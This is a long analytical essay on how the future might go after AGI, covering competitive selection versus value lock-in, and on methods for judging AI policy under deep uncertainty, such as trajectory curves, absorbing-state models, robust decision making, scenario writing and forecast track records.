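The argument that such a future would be bad has three premises:

1. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest.
2. What spreads fastest need not be valuable.
3. Nothing stops this selection before most of what is valuable has gone.

Imagine two groups of settlements. The first owns 99 percent of all resources but spends part of its income on music, leisure and care for the weak, so it grows by 2 percent a year. The second spends everything on expansion and grows by 3 percent. After about 470 years the second group owns half of everything, and after another 470 it owns 99 percent. AI systems that can copy themselves might compete much faster. If the second group gained on the first by 10 percent a year instead of 1, it would own half of everything in 48 years.

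The first premise holds only if conditions stay the same long enough for selection to work. Assadi points out that many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. This may be partly because technology changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to spread before they become outdated. People in rich countries also live far above subsistence and can afford to spend money on things that bring no advantage. Both conditions could end. If technological progress slowed and populations grew until resources were scarce again, selection would have enough time.

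### What it would mean for goodness to lose

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether goodness can compete, and distinguished several worries that people often run together:

- *Human workers lose.* Carlsmith considers this almost certain in the long run, but human values could still win. Parents who hire a guard for their children supply the values while the guard supplies the work, and AI systems could work for people in the same way.
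- *AI with good aims is harder to build.* Better alignment research could shrink this handicap, which comes partly from the difficulty of measuring what people care about.
- *Everyone loses.* This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and rivals could escape it by making an agreement and keeping it.
- *Good values are a disadvantage in themselves.* Someone who refuses to lie, enslave or torture has fewer strategies to choose from than someone who will do anything.

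Carlsmith thinks the last problem is the hardest, because it would remain even if alignment were solved and everyone were good at negotiating. His extreme case is the *locust*, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips has a reason to agree to slower, less wasteful expansion, because it needs resources left over to make the paperclips. A locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, so it would gain nothing from such an agreement.

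Nobody has built a locust, and Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to pick, out of all possible values, the ones that would do best against good ones. But the worry applies even if a pure locust never appears, because if agents that care slightly more about growth for its own sake do slightly better, each generation could care a little more about it than the last.

A world of locusts might have some value. They would have to be intelligent to build spacecraft and defeat one another, and they might be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive. So the second premise is plausible but unproven. Its defenders need to show only that the traits that maximize growth differ somewhat from the traits that maximize value, because strong enough selection for growth would then widen the difference.

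### Copying the winners

The most direct reply is that agents with good values can do whatever their rivals do, and differ only in how they use the resources at the end. Paul Christiano calls this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. In the example above, the first group could give up music, grow by 3 percent a year, keep its 99 percent share and return to music later.

This works only if the competition ends. A group that starts to enjoy its wealth while a rival is still expanding loses ground, so in an endless contest it would have to live exactly as its rivals do. Competition could end if defence became much easier than attack. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whose hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances in space might protect people in the same way. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of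 this at about 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locusts unrestrained would cost roughly 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone feels confident about how wars in space would go.

If the most competitive strategy involves tyranny or great suffering, a group that copies it for a thousand years will have caused much of the harm it wanted to prevent. The reply therefore works well only for people who care about the final result and not about how they treat others on the way. It also fails if speed decides the contest and careful people need time to think.

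### Coordination, and trust as a product of competition

Rivals can sometimes stop a harmful contest without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot, moved to the next one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi suggests that technology could make larger agreements like this possible, for example if rival states jointly built machines to enforce a treaty.

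A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it would be to trust such machines. Entrants had to write warhead-inspection code that looked harmless but would secretly help a state cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear warhead. A state could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Locusts are a different problem because they don't want an agreement at all, so everyone else would have to agree to prevent them from arising or to contain them.

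Beren Millidge argued at a workshop in December 2025 that competition itself may also produce things worth having. Groups whose members trust each other tend to defeat groups whose members cheat, so people evolved affection, a sense of fairness and a wish to punish cheats. Fierce competition doesn't have to make everything alike, either. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in the same water, but many species coexist because the more common a species becomes, the more the others gain by specialising against it.

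This history is a counterexample to the idea that competition always destroys value, but AI might change the conditions that made kindness useful. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out, case by case, when stealing would benefit them. Millidge acknowledges that an AI able to do the calculation might not need the rule, and that the strongest agents gain less from cooperating if differences in power become very large. Critics of the talk added that humans cooperate mostly with others of similar strength and often treat other animals badly. Even if AI systems trusted one another deeply, they could still have no use for people.

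### When rulers need people less

A similar problem arises between a state and its citizens. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that for most of history land was the bottleneck in the economy and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made workers the bottleneck, and AI could reverse this by making labour as easy to reproduce as machinery. The AI researcher David Duvenaud, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, calls liberal democracy a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. Moritz von Knebel likewise traces modern democracy to unusual conditions that may not last.

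Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and Allan Dafoe have studied the history of such reversals and argue that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Schaeffer's (2025) notes on a talk by MacInnes list three routes to a bad future with AI: bad technology, bad actors and "bad evolution". The third can happen without bad actors. Suppose a state spends 10 on its people's health and schooling and gets back 15 in taxes and military strength. Even a ruler who despises the public will spend the money. If AI lowers the return to 4, the state loses 6, and a rival that stops spending on its people can put that 6 into its army. A ruler who cares about the public then has to choose between its welfare and its safety.

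The pressure would be weaker in a very rich world, where 6 might be too little to decide a war. In a reply to MacInnes, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain welfare. That is encouraging if the United States and China come to dominate the world, but they might not reach that equilibrium.

### How likely is a future that nobody chose?

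Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. Assadi gives no estimates. Someone who thinks each safeguard has a 60 percent chance of existing would get 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. To get below 1 percent, a person would need to be about 78 percent sure of each safeguard, even after assuming that the others had failed.

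The formula shows why the possibility is hard to dismiss, but it is not a forecast. Rivals without any of the safeguards might still leave each other enough room to live as they like. But a safeguard also has to last. A world government that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

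### How one set of values could last

The opposite possibility is *lock-in*, in which an early choice settles some feature of the world for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to lock in a wide variety of values. They think an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years, though they don't predict that this will happen.

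MacAskill sorts the mechanisms into two groups in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Some give people greater control over the future:

- *AI that enforces a constitution.* Its owners could store copies in many places and restart the original to check whether later versions still followed it.
- *Very long lives.* Rulers, or digital copies of them, could stay in office indefinitely.
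- *Designed successors.* Parents or governments could choose the values of the next generation, human or digital. Even a free society might entrench the morals of its day this way.
- *Self-modification.* A zealot could remove the ability to doubt.

Other mechanisms reduce disruption. If people had already invented nearly everything that can be invented, new technology would no longer upset old regimes. A single dominant power would have no rivals to fear, and if defence were easy enough, many small powers would not need to fear each other.

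Storing values accurately is easier than ensuring that AI systems stay faithful to them. If each copy of a digital record has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. An institution could also have several AI systems vote, in case the values of some had drifted. But these error rates hold only if errors are independent, and AI systems that share a flaw from training could all go wrong together. *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore less certain that AI would stay faithful to its instructions than that people could preserve them.

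To last, a regime needs both control and freedom from disruption. Hitler intended his empire to last a thousand years, but other states defeated it after twelve, and loyalty at home could not have prevented that. Long life wouldn't be enough either, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in the same work, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A regime that used AI for its army and police would be much harder to remove, because soldiers could no longer change sides.

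A regime does not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a *lock-in escape velocity*, in which leaders use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. The total risk of losing power then stays limited, as with a falling hazard rate. If leaders had a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period and halved that chance in each later period, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing it.

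MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control. This is a personal judgement, but early choices would still be important if the figure were much smaller.

### Endless competition or early lock-in

Without any lock-in, a ban on locusts or on weapons that could end civilisation would last only until somebody broke it. But locking in too much too early could make one faction's mistakes permanent. If a world power had been able to lock in its values in 1800, slavery might have survived. A worldwide dictatorship would also have no better-run neighbour to make it look bad, which is one reason Assadi urges caution about creating a world government to stop competition.

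Early lock-in looks like the more urgent danger. In the example of the two groups, selection needed centuries to overcome a large majority, while a faction with a decisive lead in AI might entrench itself within decades. Fear of losing to a rival in the long run can also lead to early lock-in. People who worry that a fascist regime might one day take over have a reason to lock in liberal values first, and fascists can reason the same way. Each side could then race to build AI in order to settle the future before the other does.

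People could instead lock in very little. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from sources people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that people could use a short period of reflection to secure a longer one, much as a regime uses power to gain more. This seems better than either extreme, but it needs some of the same tools as a dictatorship, including AI that enforces rules nobody can easily overturn. MacAskill also warns that an agreement on a few minimal norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. Much would depend on who interprets the rules and whether the public could replace those people.

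### Proposals for a good stable state

Duvenaud and others have organised workshops in July 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 on what could follow AGI. Speakers have proposed very different good outcomes. Richard Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in power and hopes their unequal relationships can be healthy, like those between parent and child. Beatrice Erkers described one future in which countries agree to limit AI that acts independently, and another in which many separate groups develop technology without central control. Aviv Ovadya wants to strengthen democracy, perhaps with AI delegates that represent citizens. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the May 2026 meeting, also lists talks by Seb Krier on bargaining at a very large scale and by Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future".

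These proposals protect people in different ways. Ngo's depends on the strong continuing to care about the weak, and an audience member asked how that care would begin. Bargaining protects only those who have something to offer or the power to refuse. An agreed limit on AI protects people only if the parties keep to it despite incentives to break it.

After the first workshop, the organisers wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to still count after AGI arrives. They thought the best plan was still to ask AI for advice and hope that property rights hold. But hunter-gatherers' claims to their land did not hold against farmers, and most people today own too little to live on if their work loses its value. Paying everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's present output. A much richer economy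 could easily afford that, but somebody would still have to make its owners pay. After the second workshop, the organisers saw some agreement on useful ways to approach the subject, but still no good answers. The programme for the third included the question of whether any equilibrium preserves human values that are not competitive.

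## Methods for judging a long path under deep uncertainty

Nobody has yet described a good state after AGI that would clearly last, so people have to judge the present path without a fixed goal. They can still compare possible futures, ask how long a change would last, or look for plans that work in many scenarios.

### History as a curve of value

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve showing the value humanity produces each year over time. That value could be happiness, knowledge or anything else that can be added up. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. To judge an action, one draws the curve with and without it and measures the area between the two.

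Ord separates four ways to change the curve:

- An *advancement* makes everything happen earlier by a fixed time.
- A *speed-up* makes history run faster by a fixed percentage from now on.
- A *gain* makes every year better by the same amount.
- An *enhancement* makes every year better by the same percentage.

The value of faster progress depends on what ends humanity. If the sun burns out on a fixed date, faster progress gives people more time at the highest level of progress they reach. But Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of an invention that kills everyone shortly after it is made. In that case, faster progress would also bring the end forward.

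Take an invented future of 1,000 years that is worth 1 a year today, 10 a year at the end and 8 a year on average, or 8,000 in total. An advancement of one year adds a year at the final level and skips a year at today's level, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, people lose today's year and get nothing in return. Ord's formulas give these results:

| Change | End date fixed | End comes sooner too |
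|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +9 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 percent | +20 | −79 |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | +10 | (timing unchanged) |
| Enhancement of 1 percent | +80 | (timing unchanged) |

If the same future lasted 10,000 years, the advancement would still be worth 9, but the enhancement would be worth 800. Reducing the risk of an early catastrophe works like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 percent.

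Slowing AI for a year is roughly the opposite of an advancement. In this example, the loss is at most 9 out of 8,000, and raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.1 percent would make up for it. For a future of a million years, Ord estimates that a one-year advancement matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. On this view, a slowdown should be judged almost entirely by its effect on risk and on the quality of what follows.

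The method's main weakness is that nobody knows the shape of the curve. Ord avoids this problem by considering only small, simple changes, whose value depends on a few numbers such as the length of the future. Real actions have more complicated effects. Faster AI progress might shorten a dangerous period, for example, which a plain advancement doesn't capture. The method also assumes that value adds up over time, and it leaves out rights and rules that people should not break for any amount of value.

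### Significance, persistence and contingency

Many apparent improvements would have happened anyway. Ord notes that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) builds this problem into a test with three parts:

- *Significance* is how much better or worse the world is, on average, while a new state of affairs lasts.
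- *Persistence* is how long it lasts.
- *Contingency* is the share of that time in which the world would not have been in that state anyway.

Multiplying the three gives the value of bringing the state about. Suppose a safety law makes the world better by 2 units a year and lasts 50 years, but another government would have introduced it ten years later anyway. Its contingency is 10/50 = 0.2, so passing it early is worth 2 × 50 × 0.2 = 20 units instead of 100.

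Anthropic's postponed training run was contingent, since no law or accident forced it, but a six-week delay has little persistence unless other companies copy it. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies might stay for decades, but if governments were about to require them anyway, a company that invited them in early would deserve credit for only the first few years.

If each of the three guesses could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low. The persistence of a slowdown is especially hard to guess, and a single number for how long it lasts leaves out what happens when it ends.

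### What a fragile slowdown is worth

A model with two absorbing states, a disaster and a good outcome, can include both. Until the world reaches one of them, developers are either racing or pacing. All the yearly odds are invented:

| | Disaster | Good outcome | Switch | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 10% | 5% (to pacing) | 80% |
| Pacing | 1% | 8% | 3% (to racing) | 88% |

Let R be the chance of eventually reaching the good outcome from racing, and P the chance from pacing. Each is the chance of getting there this year plus the chance of getting there later from wherever the year ends:

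R = 0.10 + 0.80R + 0.05P

P = 0.08 + 0.88P + 0.03R

In the solution, a world that starts by racing reaches the good outcome 71 percent of the time (R = 0.71), and one that starts by pacing reaches it 84 percent of the time (P = 0.84). A world that starts by pacing takes about ten years on average to reach either ending, compared with seven and a half for one that starts by racing.

If the chance that pacing collapses into racing is 12 percent each year instead of 3 percent, P falls from 84 to 78 percent. The whole drop comes from the more frequent collapses, because each year of pacing is as safe as before and just as likely to lead to the good outcome. The value of a path therefore depends partly on how stable it is, even though stability and goodness are separate questions.

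A fragile slowdown can even be worse than none. Forethought warned that a race after the collapse of Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, could be far more dangerous than a race today. Suppose a race that follows a collapse carries a 15 percent yearly chance of disaster instead of 5 percent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 3 percent, pacing does better than racing, at 78 percent against 70. If it is 12 percent, pacing does worse, at 63 percent against 66. The two do equally well at 9 percent.

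Nobody knows the odds that the model takes as inputs, and they would not stay constant for years. The model also has no state for a disaster from which people recover. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts, but it does show which numbers matter. A negotiator comparing the yearly dangers of racing and pacing would also need to know how often slowdowns collapse and what the race would be like afterwards.

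### Plans that fail in few futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, offers a method for people who can't agree on the odds. It defines *deep uncertainty* by three conditions, all of which apply to AI: analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how a system works, how likely different possibilities are, or which outcomes are better.

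*Robust decision making* starts with a list of possible actions, a list of uncertainties outside anyone's control, a computer model that links them to outcomes, and several standards for judging those outcomes. Analysts run the model on hundreds to millions of combinations of actions and uncertainties. For each one, they calculate a plan's *regret*, or how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. They then search for futures in which a promising plan fails, improve the plan and search again. They end up with a plan that has low regret in most futures and a description of the futures in which it still fails.

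Here is a tiny version with three futures and invented scores out of 100, with regret in brackets:

| Plan | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | A rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 (0) | 20 (60) | 60 (0) |
| Pause for ten years whatever happens | 70 (20) | 80 (0) | 30 (30) |
| Slow down, but adjust to safety tests and cheating | 85 (5) | 70 (10) | 50 (10) |

The adjustable slowdown is not the best plan in any of the futures, but its regret is never above 10. Someone who was 90 percent sure that alignment is easy, and gave 5 percent to each of the other two futures, would still race, because racing would score 85 on average, against 82.5 for the slowdown. Robust decision making suits people who don't trust their own probabilities enough to rely on that average.

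Lempert and colleagues tested the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They tried 16 fixed plans for reducing pollution per unit of output in rich and poor regions. A mild plan did well when judged by living standards in rich countries but failed badly by a measure that included poor countries and the environment, mainly in futures where the economy grew faster than technology became cleaner. A crash programme did well in many of those futures but cost too much in others. Every fixed plan failed by at least one measure in a wide range of futures.

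Plans that could adjust did better. The most successful one set a pollution target for 2010 but relaxed it if the yearly cost exceeded 1 percent of GDP. The computer still found futures in which this plan failed, including one in which pollution caused waves of epidemics in poor countries. Analysts can then work out how likely such futures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice, and the people responsible for the decision can judge whether they are that likely.

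The results are only as good as the computer model. In the epidemic scenario, the simulated leaders of poor countries placed no value on human health, which was more an oddity of the program than a finding about the world. The model also left out spending on education and scientific research. Similarly, a model of AI development that left out the theft of algorithms could never show a plan failing because of it.

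Governments and think tanks usually work with far fewer futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios for testing policies. If each uncertainty had only three possible values, there would be 729 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. A minister can read five scenarios, but using so few can make a plan look safer than it is. In the RAND study, the mild plan did well in all three scenarios published by an environmental research group, but it failed after a small change to the assumptions behind the most pessimistic one.

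### Writing the plan out

A written scenario can expose mistakes that a simulation would miss. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write a concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether any company or government could do better by acting differently, which is a check for a Nash equilibrium. If a country in the story keeps to a treaty it would gain by breaking, the writer needs to explain why.

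The group found a gap in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could do all programming, but realised that much of the technology for verifying an agreement did not exist yet. It therefore added a crash programme to build that technology earlier in the story.

Other proposals fail in different ways. A plan to beat China to AGI may leave out what the United States would do with a one-year lead. A law that makes AI companies pay for damage may prevent some risky releases, but it does little to help a developer that distrusts its own AI but has a Chinese rival two months behind. The group treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, so a proposal that has one may still be rejected.

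The main danger is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. If a plan has 20 steps and each is 95 percent likely to go as written, the whole plan has a 36 percent chance of doing so. The search for better moves may also misrepresent leaders who don't act in their own interests. A reader of the proposal objected that some of Donald Trump's decisions, such as tariffs, seem to come from ego or whim.

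Detail is useful because it makes a plan easier to criticize. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader argued that much more efficient kinds of computing could gain ground between 2030 and 2035, which would undermine a plan that relies on controlling large data centres. One could test this objection with robust decision making by varying the cost of computing to find where the plan fails. It works well to write and criticize a detailed plan before running simulations, because a simulation can only vary assumptions that somebody has already noticed.

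### How AI forecasts have scored

All these methods need some idea of what AI will be able to do and when. Todd's review of October 2026 also shows how groups of forecasters differed. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
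| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI does three-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Very fast progress, with the top AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | 70–90 percent of the predicted pace, but about $65 billion |
| Company leaders | Advances within six months | Within about six to 18 months |
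| Todd | 23 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |

Todd's forecast for the programming test was well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20.

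Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were too low for a test of simple computer use (60 percent against 72.6) and even lower relative to the result for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 against 82). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. A long forecast has to cover both how well AI will do on tests and how society will react, and society's reaction is harder to forecast.

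People are also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

The errors grow with time. Suppose a forecaster expects some quantity to double every year, but it grows 2.5-fold. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4 after 18 months, 9 after ten years and 87 after twenty. The recent mistakes are evidence that long forecasts should have wide ranges and that people should revise their plans every year or two. They don't show that forecasts for 2050 are too low, because growth could hit a limit before then.

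Some long-range forecasts depend little on technical knowledge. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend mostly on people's views of history and technological change. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a trend based on the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams was right that technology would keep accelerating for a long time, but nobody could have used his prediction to plan for AI.

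AI might now improve the forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But judging a path requires conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of disaster would fall if developers agreed to slow down. It is not yet clear how well AI makes these forecasts, which are hard to score because people only see what happened after the choice they made.

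### Cluelessness

Better forecasts might not be enough. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects. She calls the first *simple* cluelessness. For example, helping someone across a road changes the timing of many later events, and therefore which children people conceive, and one of their descendants might be a tyrant or a great doctor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out and the help is still worth giving.

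*Complex* cluelessness is more troubling, because there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing AI development, for example, gives alignment researchers more time, but it may also let a less careful developer take the lead, concentrate power in a few companies or make a later race more dangerous. Being unable to measure these effects is no reason to assume they cancel out.

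The absorbing-state model shows how this can prevent any ranking. If a collapse of pacing makes the next race more dangerous, pacing is better than racing when its yearly chance of collapse is below 9 percent, and worse when the chance is higher. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 5 and 15 percent has no reason to prefer either. A defender of expected value could reply that people have to choose anyway and should use their best single estimate. That gives an answer, but considering another effect may reverse it.

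Complex cluelessness affects some choices more than others. Research that would make a slowdown less likely to collapse looks good under almost any estimate, because people can still decline a durable slowdown if they have the option. The research could do harm, for instance by giving governments better surveillance tools, but there are fewer strong reasons against it than against the slowdown itself.

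### When effects fade with time

Christian Tarsney's paper *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quantifies a related objection. Even an action with a known good effect may make less difference over time, because later events can cancel it. A government might save a species that an asteroid wipes out 500 years later, or prevent a dictatorship that a revolution would have ended anyway.

Suppose an effect produces one unit of benefit a year, and each year there is a chance r that some event permanently cancels it. The expected total benefit is then about 1/r units. If r is 1 percent, that is about 100 years of benefit, even if humanity survives for a million years, and if r is 0.1 percent, it is about 1,000 years.

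Tarsney compares a steady civilisation with one that spreads through space, so that its value grows with the cube of time. Halving r doubles the expected value of an effect in the steady civilisation but multiplies it by 16 in the expanding one, where the total is proportional to 1/r⁴. Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

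Uncertainty about r can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose r is 90 percent likely to be 1 percent a year and 10 percent likely to be 0.001 percent. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,090 years, and about 99 percent of it comes from the less likely case.

Ord replies that an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, that people could prevent it by working together, and that nobody could recover from it afterwards. Preventing extinction should therefore make a lasting difference. This is a strong argument about the bad outcome, but humanity could survive this century and die out in the next, which would end the benefit of having survived. For the difference to last, the good outcome also has to be an absorbing state, meaning one that later events can't undo.

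In the absorbing-state example with the original odds, starting with pacing raises the chance of the good outcome by about 13 percentage points, and this difference lasts forever because society never leaves the good state. If a good society instead had a 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year, the difference would fall to about 5 points after 1,000 years and to less than a tenth of a point after 5,000. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how long people can make a good society last. If the yearly risk kept falling, part of the difference could last indefinitely.

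The problem Greaves raises would remain even if the two endings were truly permanent. We could foresee that the effect of reaching one of them would last, but not which of today's actions makes the good one more likely. That depends on short-run questions, such as how a rival would respond to a slowdown. Forecasters can at least check their answers to these questions within a few years.
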